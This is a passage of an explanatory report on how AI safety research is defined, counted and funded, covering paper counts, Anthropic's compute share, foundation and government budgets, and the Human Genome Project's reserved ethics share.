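Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems and asking it to predict those of the next generation, using only information available beforehand. If most of the predictions were right, supporters of waiting would find it much harder to argue that early research studies the wrong systems. If most were wrong, funders would have a good reason to spend less on specific dangers and more on general tools.

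The choice also depends on how long safety findings last. To test this, a team could develop a fix on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next two, and then put those models through ordinary training on other tasks. The August study didn't test whether its improvements survive that much further training. The case for funding research early rather than waiting is stronger if a fix lasts than if researchers have to rebuild it each time.

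The case for early funding depends partly on whether late research can catch up. To test this, researchers could choose a failure that had no benchmark when it first appeared, and record how long it took to build one, find a fix and get the fix working in a released model. They would also have to measure the harm done in the meantime. If catching up regularly took weeks and the harm was small, the case for paying years ahead would be weaker, at least for mistakes that people can correct.

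That evidence wouldn't apply to harm that nobody can undo. Bengio and colleagues would require developers to show beforehand that the risk is acceptably low, and a record of quick repairs elsewhere wouldn't show that. Someone who wants evidence before funding safety research can reject this requirement as too strict for a danger nobody has seen, but should then be able to name a measurement that could be made before a catastrophe and would be enough to justify the funding.

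## How safety research is counted and what counts of papers show

Anyone who wants to set a minimum share for safety research, or to argue that it gets too little, first has to count it. Only the companies know how much money and compute they devote to it, so most public figures come from counts of papers. These counts don't measure spending, though people often quote them as if they did, and changing the definition of safety research can change any of them several-fold.

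### One developer, nine safety shares

The developer in this example is invented. In one year it spends $10 billion: $4 billion on serving customers, $2 billion on the final training run of its next model, and $4 billion on all its other research. Four kinds of work might count as safety research, and they are all part of that last $4 billion:

- $120 million on interpretability and on monitoring models for deception
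- $80 million on testing for dangerous capabilities
- $400 million on training with human feedback, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests
- $300 million on reducing bias and factual errors

A foundation worried about losing control of AI might count only the first item. A government evaluator would probably count the first two, and the company's press office would count all four.

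| What counts as safety research | Share of all spending ($10 billion) | Share of research, with the final training run ($6 billion) | Share of research, without it ($4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring ($120 million) | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| The same plus dangerous-capability tests ($200 million) | 2.0% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| All four kinds of work ($900 million) | 9.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |

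All nine figures are accurate, and the highest is almost 19 times the lowest. The choice of definition changes the share by a factor of 7.5, and the choice of denominator changes it by a factor of 2.5. If a law set a 5 percent minimum, the company would fail under the narrowest definition and pass under the broadest, whichever denominator the law used. More than half of the money the broadest definition adds is for training with human feedback, which makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

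### What each kind of count misses

Compute is probably the most exact of the four counts, because a company's scheduling software records how many chips each job used and for how long. But the people who start the jobs usually label them, and a label such as "monitoring" can cover many kinds of work. A company could also choose a favorable week to report, and Anthropic's published figure covers only one week. Compute records also leave out staff time, such as the two months a team might spend designing an experiment that runs for an hour.

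Spending figures include salaries as well as chips, and people can compare them with other budgets. But they depend on accounting choices that outsiders rarely see, such as the price a company charges its own teams for computing. If an hour on a chip costs the company $1 and customers pay $3, recording the safety team's hours at the customer price triples its computing budget without funding more experiments. Projects can also be mislabeled, as US auditors found when they checked nanotechnology projects that agencies had listed as risk research.

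*Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that relies on a 2025 analysis of the field, puts safety staff at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, counting only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The page also cites a much higher estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, which includes researchers at large developers and universities. Neither estimate comes with a total for all AI researchers, so neither gives the share who work on safety. A company could raise its reported share of safety staff by changing job titles, or by counting everyone who spends a day a week on safety as a safety researcher.

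Of the four measures, only paper counts allow comparisons between countries. A paper that took one student a month counts as much as one that took 20 people a year. Authors can also raise the count by splitting one study into three papers, or by putting "safe" in the title of a paper that isn't about safety. A larger problem is that the counts leave out unpublished research, especially on capability.

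### The Observatory's 2 percent

The best-known count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on AI safety released between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output grew by 312 percent over that period, but safety made up only about 2 percent of all AI research because AI research as a whole was growing too. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 and also put the share at 2 percent.

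ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as research that directly helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes explainability, bias and resistance to malicious inputs, as well as alignment and the control of AI systems. The definition leaves out most work on privacy and public policy, research agendas, and the use of AI against problems that exist without it, such as computer break-ins. It therefore probably excludes much of the governance research called for in the International Dialogues statement. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the field criticised the widening of "AI safety" beyond existential risk to topics such as bias, while others praised it.

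ETO trained a classifier to sort AI papers because there are too many for people to read. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers at the Georgetown centre independently marked 256 of them again, and the two sets of judgements matched 75 percent of the time. If trained people using the same written definition disagree about a quarter of the abstracts, auditors enforcing a legal minimum share for safety research would presumably disagree about many company projects, which may have no clear description at all.

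The team then wrote 83 rough sorting rules, most of them based on keywords or dates, and used them to label a larger set of articles from which the classifier learned. In tests, 73.1 percent of the articles it marked as safety research really were, and it found 79.8 percent of those it should have found. The two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of every 1,000 articles it marks, 731 are correct, and the true total is

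731 ÷ 0.798 = 916

so the count is about 9 percent too high. It could be further off in practice. ETO drew some of its hand-marked articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, where such papers are common. Among AI papers in general they are rare, so false alarms could make up a larger part of what the classifier picks out.

The count also covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and it omits all research that isn't public, including military and commercial work.

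An older method classifies groups of papers that cite one another instead of individual papers. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched for groups with safety keywords, read samples by hand and kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers. This method finds papers that use unusual vocabulary, but it misses safety papers scattered through other groups, and the study covered only three topics. The study is also hard to repeat because the map of citations had a major update before it was published, and the original groups no longer existed in the same form.

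### A newer figure of about 3 percent

ETO's online Research Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists the number of safety articles and of all AI articles by country, and dividing the first by the second gives each country's safety share. The last column compares the growth of safety articles with that of all AI articles.

| Country of at least one author | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share of papers | Share in 2024 as a multiple of 2019 |
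|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 5.1 |

Safety's share of AI articles worldwide can be estimated from ETO's data, though the safety pages don't give it. ETO credits American authors with 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies a world total of about 56,000. It credits Chinese authors with 25 percent of all AI articles, which implies a world total of about 1.84 million. Safety's share is therefore about 3 percent, though rounding in the percentages could move it by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

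The rise from 2 percent to 3 is probably smaller than it looks. The first figure was rounded and might have been nearly 2.5 percent. The underlying data have also changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a new classification of research fields and better records of where authors work. The growth rates are better evidence because they compare years within one edition. In all five countries, the number of safety articles grew faster than the number of AI articles overall. Because the 3 percent figure covers six years, the share for 2024 alone is probably higher. At the leading machine-learning conferences, the safety share began rising steeply around 2023 and is now well above 3 percent.

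China's low share may be misleading. Both of its totals leave out articles published only in Chinese, and nobody knows whether safety research is more or less likely than other AI research to appear in English.

The denominator also includes much more than the research that worries most supporters of a minimum. By ETO's estimate, about a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application, and China's State Grid, which runs power lines, is one of the ten companies that publish the most AI articles. A paper on predicting faults in an electrical substation counts as AI research here, though it has little to do with whether a frontier developer is neglecting safety.

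The company figures have the same weakness. Calculated the same way, safety's share of AI articles is 9.0 percent at IBM, 7.9 percent at Amazon, 7.1 percent at Meta, 7.0 percent at Microsoft and 3.4 percent at Alibaba. IBM's share is well above Meta's, although Meta is much closer to the frontier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, the last of which is Baidu with 76.

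### What frontier developers publish

Researchers who study those companies have to use the companies' own websites. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's language model Gemini estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else. Finke counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share over time.

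OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was falling steeply, which surprised Finke, who had expected better from the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or almost did, so the data can't support a firm ranking.

The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If half the posts in a year were about safety, that year's share would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points from chance alone. For OpenAI, with six posts a year, the margin would be more than 30 points. Fitting a curve reduces this noise by using data from neighbouring years, but can't remove it.

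The fall at Anthropic may also come partly from where the company publishes. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't searched. Finke suggested that Anthropic's product teams may also have begun to publish more. If a company publishes 10 safety posts every year and its other posts increase from 10 to 30, its safety share drops from 50 to 25 percent while its safety research stays the same.

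Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and Google DeepMind's index includes ordinary papers that a company would never feature on its front page. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research, which it can share freely, so its safety share looks lower than it would if the count covered only language models. One reader thought the approach couldn't work because the important question is how much of frontier language-model research is about safety, and companies publish little of that research. Finke had called the count an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what people want to know, which seems right.

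*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that the same three developers published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving human feedback, 24 percent about interpretability, 13 percent about robustness and 11 percent about safety evaluations. None were about controlling models that might be working against their developers. The study had no figure for the developers' total research, so it gives the mix of safety research but not its share of the total, and the mix has changed since then. Counts like this can also easily go wrong. An error in the code excluded some papers from the study's first version and had to be corrected.

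Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for leaving safety work unpublished. Some of it would help attackers get around a model's defences, and some would help competitors build better models. Sometimes researchers just don't want to write a paper. A low count of papers can therefore reflect unpublished work as well as a lack of work.

The largest category, training with human feedback, is also the most disputed. If it counts as capability research, the number of safety papers falls from 80 to 49. Delaney and colleagues note that the method began as a safety technique and also makes models more helpful to users, and they see no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

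### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to determine by measurement which work counts as safety research, because they thought verbal arguments had failed to settle the question. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, means presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Defenders of alignment research, for example, distinguish what a model can do from how easily people can direct it towards a goal. Critics answer that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy people also trains it to be clever. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither can be used to predict how a model's test scores will change.

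Ren and colleagues first built a single measure of general capability from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score. The combination accounted for about 71 percent of all the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

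Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and again by score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe. They treat a correlation below 40 percent as low.

The correlation with the capability score was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades another model's answers in short conversations, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. A developer could therefore expect a better "alignment" score simply from training a larger model. Many of the other safety benchmarks in the study also had high correlations, but some did not, and the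 researchers found it hard to predict which would.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. This comparison makes their result look a little stronger than it is, because their capability score averages many tests, which makes it less noisy than any single test and so better correlated with other measures. A capability score that explains 71 percent of the variation should correlate at around 84 percent with a typical capability benchmark. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena is clearly lower and so probably measures something else as well.

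The study is good evidence against counting a higher score on such a benchmark as safety progress. It is weaker evidence about which research to count, because it compares different models and doesn't follow the effect of any one project. For example, larger models may make fewer false statements, so a benchmark of false statements would correlate highly with capability. But a team might still find a way to halve one model's false statements without making it better at mathematics, and most definitions would count that work as safety research.

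Some useful work, such as training with human feedback, improves both safety and general capability. A rule that excluded everything with a capability benefit would have excluded it. Ren and colleagues want to define safety research as work on goals that researchers can show, by measurement, to be separate from general capability. This definition would stop companies from claiming safety credit just for making models larger, but it could also push them away from safety methods that customers like, which are the ones most likely to spread.

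A fairer test would compare safety and capability scores before and after each project. If two projects each raise a safety score by 20 points, but one raises a capability score by 1 point and the other by 15, a regulator could give the first full credit and the second only partial credit. Auditors in the AI Futures Project's alternative plan would need something like this to estimate how much capability a company gains from its private safety research. Measuring every project would be expensive, and this method would fail for research that doesn't change any score, such as a study showing that a popular safety test doesn't work.

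Companies could also adapt to a correlation test. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and a developer could easily find a trivial one unrelated to capability and spend its safety budget on that.

### How scorecards treat funding

Scorecards avoid some of these problems by grading companies' practices. Finke considers the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, a much better version of the publication count. Grades can reflect things that don't appear in papers, such as whether a company has a plan for a dangerous model. But they can't replace a figure for the share of a research budget spent on safety, because a company can earn a good grade for its policies without disclosing what it spends.

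The newest example for countries is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Its researchers assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. On safety research, they recorded whether each country had a national research body or programme and whether its government had set up dedicated funding. Another item covered budgets for AI governance, including money for AI safety institutes. All of these are yes-or-no questions, so a government that gives $1 million a year to safety research gets the same answer as one that gives $100 million.

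Eleven of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for safety research. A country could reach the second tier without dedicated funding if it had a national research body, an official method for assessing AI risks and at least one recent official report. A "no" is also uncertain, since it means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

The World Internet Conference presents the results as a measure of readiness and doesn't rank countries. Yes-or-no questions are reasonable for that purpose, but they are a poor guide to whether funding is keeping up, because a government could cut its safety research programme by nine tenths and stay in the same tier.

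## How much money and compute goes to safety research now

Most budgets are private, and papers are a poor guide to them. Anthropic seems to be the only frontier developer for which outsiders can estimate the share spent on safety with any confidence, though that estimate combines two sets of figures that don't quite match. Foundations publish many of their grants without separating research from other work. Governments announce funding for their safety institutes but rarely give a total for AI research for comparison.

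### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety received 6 percent of all its AI research compute in one week of July, and 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. The company called both figures conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

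How conservative Anthropic's rule is depends on how much research helps safety and capability equally. Suppose a company has 1,000 research chips. Sixty run work that is mainly about safety, 80 run work that helps both equally, and 860 run capability research. Anthropic's rule counts only the first 60 chips, so the safety share is 6 percent. Splitting the shared work evenly would make it 10 percent, and counting all of it as safety would make it 14 percent.

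The share would be lower under the stricter rule that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. If 20 of the 60 safety chips ran experiments that also helped the company train better models, the share would fall to 4 percent.

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). That is true of total compute but not of the share spent on safety, and Gan points out that Anthropic's 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like this one, which would help if they can check the labels as well as the totals.

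Measuring the safety share over a single week can also be misleading, because capability research tends to come in bursts. Suppose a safety team uses 60 chips every week, while the capability teams use 940 in an ordinary week and 1,880 during a large training run. The safety share falls from 6 percent in an ordinary week to about 3 percent during the training run, although the safety team's work hasn't changed.

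The 12 percent figure allows a rough deduction about the rest. If AI-run research is part of the same total, it can't have used more than half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of one half is already 6 percent of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research was 4 percent:

(6% − ¼ × 12%) ÷ ¾ = 4%

If AI-run research then grew to half of the total and neither of these shares changed, the overall safety share would rise to 8 percent, even if no one at the company had decided to favour safety. It could also fall if the new AI-run work were mostly about capability.

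### From one week to dollars

The 6 percent figure comes without a dollar amount, but a rough estimate is possible. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as part of its application to sell shares to the public, contains the company's accounts. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier.

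The accounts divide costs by business function. According to Tom's Hardware, the main lines are the cost of serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would mostly fall under research and development, along with the training of new models. According to a passage Gan quotes from the filing, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan took several inputs from the filing but used the September disclosure for safety, which suggests that the filing has no safety figure.

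Tom's Hardware estimates how the compute bill divides:

| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

Applying the July share to the third row gives

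0.06 × $5.93 billion = $0.36 billion

or about 4 percent of all compute. To give safety a third of the same $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2 billion in those six months, five and a half times as much.

The $0.36 billion is only a rough estimate, partly because the week in July falls outside the period the accounts cover. Anthropic was growing so fast that even a month or two matters. By Gan's reading of the filing, its compute bill was $5.56 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $3.39 billion for the first. At the second quarter's rate, a week of compute cost about $430 million, of which safety research would have received about $17 million. That comes to $0.88 billion over a year, whereas doubling the half-year estimate gives only $0.71 billion.

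The categories don't match either, because internal use includes any work employees do with Claude, such as a lawyer asking it to summarise a contract, and not only AI research. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion went to uses other than AI research, the estimate falls to $0.28 billion. If free access to Claude cost much less than the assumed maximum, the estimate rises to at most $0.39 billion. A bigger uncertainty is whether the week was typical. Safety compute would have cost $0.18 billion if its usual share was 3 percent, and $0.53 billion if it was 9 percent.

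A team's share of compute can differ from its share of spending because some chips cost more than others. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If safety teams tend to get the older, cheaper ones, their 6 percent of chip-hours accounts for less than 6 percent of the money.

The estimate also leaves out salaries. Anthropic spent $5.32 billion in 2025 on everything other than compute, including staff, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If, hypothetically, the company employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million each a year, they would add $0.15 billion to the half-year estimate.

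Rapid growth can also raise the amount spent on safety while its share of the total falls. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use at $1.2 billion or more in the first half of 2025, about a fifth of the figure a year later. Nobody outside the company knows what part of that went to safety. If it was 12 percent, Anthropic has since halved its safety share but multiplied its safety compute by two and a half.

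### How the denominator gets lost

Bloomberg's coverage of the September disclosure is easy to misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went towards safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. A reader could easily take that as a share of all the company's computing, which would put the bill for safety monitoring at $0.54 billion to $1.07 billion in the first half of 2026, up to three times the estimate above.

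"Safety monitoring" is also a protective measure, not research. Dean and Larsen keep the two apart in an invented example of what a company might disclose:

| Use of compute in the invented example | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% |

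In this example, research with little effect on capability gets 5.9 percent of all research compute. A company that also counted the misuse classifiers could claim to spend 8 percent of its total compute on safety instead of 4 percent.

Under one proposal, a company would log every computing job with the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked, so that outsiders could judge whether "safety" was a fair description. An independent auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

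Dean and Larsen designed this audit to verify a slowdown in capability research, and it would work less well as a measure of safety research. They think auditors could use additional safeguards to limit the error to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could easily detect a company cutting capability research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth. But they couldn't enforce a 5 percent safety minimum, because the possible error would be larger than the entire 4 percent that non-capability research receives in the example. The non-capability category might also include work unrelated to safety, such as a study of how students use chatbots.

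### The other developers

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but there is no usable figure for the share that goes to safety. Estimates cited by Gan put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If half of the 2026 total goes to research, each percentage point spent on safety is $250 million. At 1 percent, OpenAI would spend less on safety compute than Anthropic probably does, and at 6 percent it would spend $1.5 billion, about twice Anthropic's probable amount. Any estimate for the whole industry depends mostly on OpenAI's safety share, which the company hasn't made public.

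Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies whose accounts also cover other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services, so an outsider would have to estimate their total AI research spending as well as their safety spending. Comparable safety figures for these two and for xAI don't seem to be available. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that people who work on AI safety generally believe Anthropic devotes the most resources to it, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with Meta and xAI further down. They may be right, but there aren't yet spending figures to confirm it.

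Chinese developers are no easier to assess. Epoch AI has broken down spending by Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else. Safety work could be in any of these four categories.

That breakdown also shows how hard it can be to estimate a company's total spending before it publishes accounts. Epoch AI used leaked projections from December 2025 to estimate Anthropic's expenses for that year at about $9.7 billion, and expected the final figure to be close. The published figure was $12.65 billion, 30 percent higher. Part of the gap may come from accounting, since the leaked loss was of a kind that usually excludes some costs, such as depreciation. Still, dividing an estimate of safety spending by $9.7 billion would have given a share nearly a third too high.

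According to Business Today, Anthropic wants other developers to publish measurements like its own but concedes that no standard method exists. Without one, a rival could report a higher safety share just by splitting shared work evenly, as in the example of the 1,000 chips.

### Foundations

Philanthropy is easier to count because many foundations list their grants. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public grants related to AI safety came to about $400 million in 2025. That total includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may have gone to risks other than AI, and it omits any unpublished grants.

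The figures for 2026 are much larger but less certain, because most are plans or projections:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Figure for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Expected total |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate, with $130 million announced so far |
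| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Plan |
| Smaller funders together | About $30 million | About $50 million | Mostly plans and estimates |

The 2025 column adds up to about $550 million and the 2026 column to about $1.8 billion. If giving reaches the 2026 total, it will have more than tripled in a year.

There are reasons to be careful with this estimate. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for AI safety is about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase assumes the second half of the year will match the first, but a single large donor could easily account for a jump of this size.

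The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. A grant to a vaccine laboratory might count as preparation for dangerous AI, but few people would call it AI safety research.

The same is true to a lesser extent of the whole table, because foundations concerned about AI also pay for policy campaigns, training courses and conferences. Nobody has published what share of their combined spending goes to research. If it were half, they would have spent about $275 million on safety research in 2025.

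Some of the money also appears twice, because a dollar that passes from one organisation to another can count as a grant by both. For example, Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own, and another fund in the table has given money through Manifund, an online platform for donations. The effect on the total is probably small.

None of these figures includes venture capital for companies that sell AI security products. Most of that money presumably pays for product development and sales. Adding a $100 million investment in a maker of AI firewalls to $100 million of interpretability grants would therefore overstate the funding for safety research.

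If the estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, the company now spends on safety research at a higher rate than all of these foundations together did in 2025. Its safety compute alone cost about $0.36 billion in half a year, while the foundations gave $0.55 billion in the full year for all purposes, including research. The foundations could overtake it again in 2026 if they carry out their plans. Anthropic spends this money on chips to study its own models, while much of the foundations' money goes to salaries for people outside the companies.

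### Governments

Government figures are smaller, and many are amounts announced for a programme rather than what it later spent. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and its budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million. That budget covers model testing and the institute's running costs as well as research.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. The British government announced it in July 2025 with about £15 million and said in February 2026 that the fund had reached £27 million. The contributors include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian institute and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, so anyone who adds the £27 million to separate totals for governments, companies and foundations will count some of it twice.

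Canada is a rare case of a government announcing its AI safety funding and its total AI funding at about the same time. Its 2024 budget included a C$2.4 billion package for AI, of which C$50 million over five years, or 2.1 percent, was for a Canadian AI safety institute. Most of the package was for computing infrastructure, which companies and universities can use for any purpose. Excluding C$2 billion as infrastructure would raise the institute's share to 12.5 percent. Neither figure is a true safety share, because the rest of the package also included money for helping businesses adopt AI and for retraining workers.

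In the United States, Congress allowed the federal standards agency to spend up to $10 million on its new AI safety institute in fiscal 2024. The Institute for Progress wants the safety institute's successor to get $84 million a year, more than eight times that amount. Other federal agencies pay for relevant research, for example through university grants on reliable machine learning, so the government's total spending is higher than the institute's budget.

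The European Union and China fund safety work within broader science and industry programmes. Calculating a total for either would require deciding which individual projects count as safety research, which would raise the same disagreements as sorting papers. For example, a robotics project that spends a tenth of its budget on checking that the robot won't hit anyone could count in full, in part or not at all.

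### Payers side by side

| Payer and period | Amount for safety | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | About $17 million (estimate) | Its AI research compute | About 6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About $0.36 billion (estimate) | All its compute, $8.95 billion | About 4% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Unknown | All its compute, $50 billion | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
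| Foundations, 2025 | About $0.55 billion, including policy and training | No matching total for AI research | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025–26 | About £66 million, including testing | No matching total for AI research | None |
| Canada's institute, over five years | C$50 million | AI package, C$2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| US institute, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | No matching total for AI research | None |
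| European Union, China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Adding up the amounts would be a mistake because they cover periods from a week to five years, and the largest unknown amounts are probably bigger than most of the known ones. Canada's 2.1 percent happens to be close to safety's 2 percent share of AI papers in the older count, but the two percentages have different numerators and denominators.

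### Why 1 to 10,000 compares unlike things

Claims that the world spends thousands of dollars on making AI more powerful for every dollar it spends on AI safety usually rely on a narrow definition of safety spending and a very broad definition of AI spending. Campaigners often make such claims, and a common ratio is 10,000 to 1.

The ratio of Anthropic's safety spending, an estimated $0.36 billion, to its total spending depends on what is counted in the total. The ratio is about 1 to 17 if the total is the company's compute for training, research and internal use in the same six months, and 1 to 25 if it is all the company's compute. Anthropic has also signed agreements for chips, data centres and computing power worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally that the Indian Express cites. Compared with that sum, the ratio is about 1 to 2,300.

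The last comparison is between six months of spending and ten years of commitments, some of which are conditional and may never be paid. Many of the chips will be used to serve customers rather than for research. Comparing research grants with total investment in data centres also mismatches time periods, because a data centre lasts for years and a grant may last for one. Chips bought this year could also run safety experiments later, so part of their cost may eventually count as safety spending.

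The numerator can also be too small. Counting only grants to non-profits leaves out all the safety research that companies do themselves. A fifth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 is about $80 million, and the ratio of that to $807 billion is almost exactly 1 to 10,000.

The 10,000-to-1 ratio may have been easier to defend when the field was tiny. AI Impacts estimated 2016 safety spending at $6.6 million, which would imply $66 billion in AI spending at that ratio. With the foundations' $550 million in 2025, annual AI spending would have to be $5.5 trillion, nearly seven times Anthropic's commitments for the whole decade.

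A ratio of safety spending to other research spending is more meaningful when both amounts come from the same payer, cover the same period and use the same unit. Among the figures available in 2026, only Anthropic's 6 percent comes close. At that rate, the company would be spending about $16 on other research compute for every dollar of safety compute. The $16 would fall to about $9 if Anthropic had the same share of joint work as the hypothetical company with 1,000 chips, and half of that work counted as safety.

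## Whether reserved shares have worked

Governments have reserved parts of research budgets before, so a minimum share for AI safety can be compared with cases where the outcome is known. The United States reserved a fixed share of its genome research budget for ethical and legal questions, and a fixed share of its federal medical research budget for AIDS. Nanotechnology never had a minimum for research on its risks, but critics tracked the share spent on them and asked for a minimum. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the only well-known case from AI.

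### Ethics in the Human Genome Project

In 1988 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. He promised to spend part of the money on the social consequences of the work. The NIH first reserved about 3 percent and soon raised that to 5. The Department of Energy, which paid for the rest of the federal project, reserved about 3 percent.

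Congress wrote the NIH's 5 percent into law in 1993 as a minimum. But if too few proposals passed scientific review in a given year, the director could certify this to Congress and spend less.

The NIH's genome budget grew from about $60 million in 1990 to about $270 million in 2000. The share reserved for ethics rose from 3 percent to 5 percent, so the reserve grew more than sevenfold, from about $1.8 million to about $13.5 million, mostly because the overall budget grew. Because the reserve was set as a share of the budget, nobody had to argue separately for ethics money each year.

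The programme paid lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists. In one group of studies in the early 1990s, researchers offered people a test for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, to see who wanted it and whether they understood the result. Few people wanted it unless they were expecting a child. The programme also set up a task force on genetic testing, which recommended closer oversight of new tests in 1997. The health department created an advisory committee on the subject the following year.

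People disagree about whether any of this changed the law. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no dependable way of turning research into policy, and wanted an independent commission to do it. The programme had a working group that gave policy advice. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disagreements about the group's funding and independence, and the agencies dissolved it soon afterwards.

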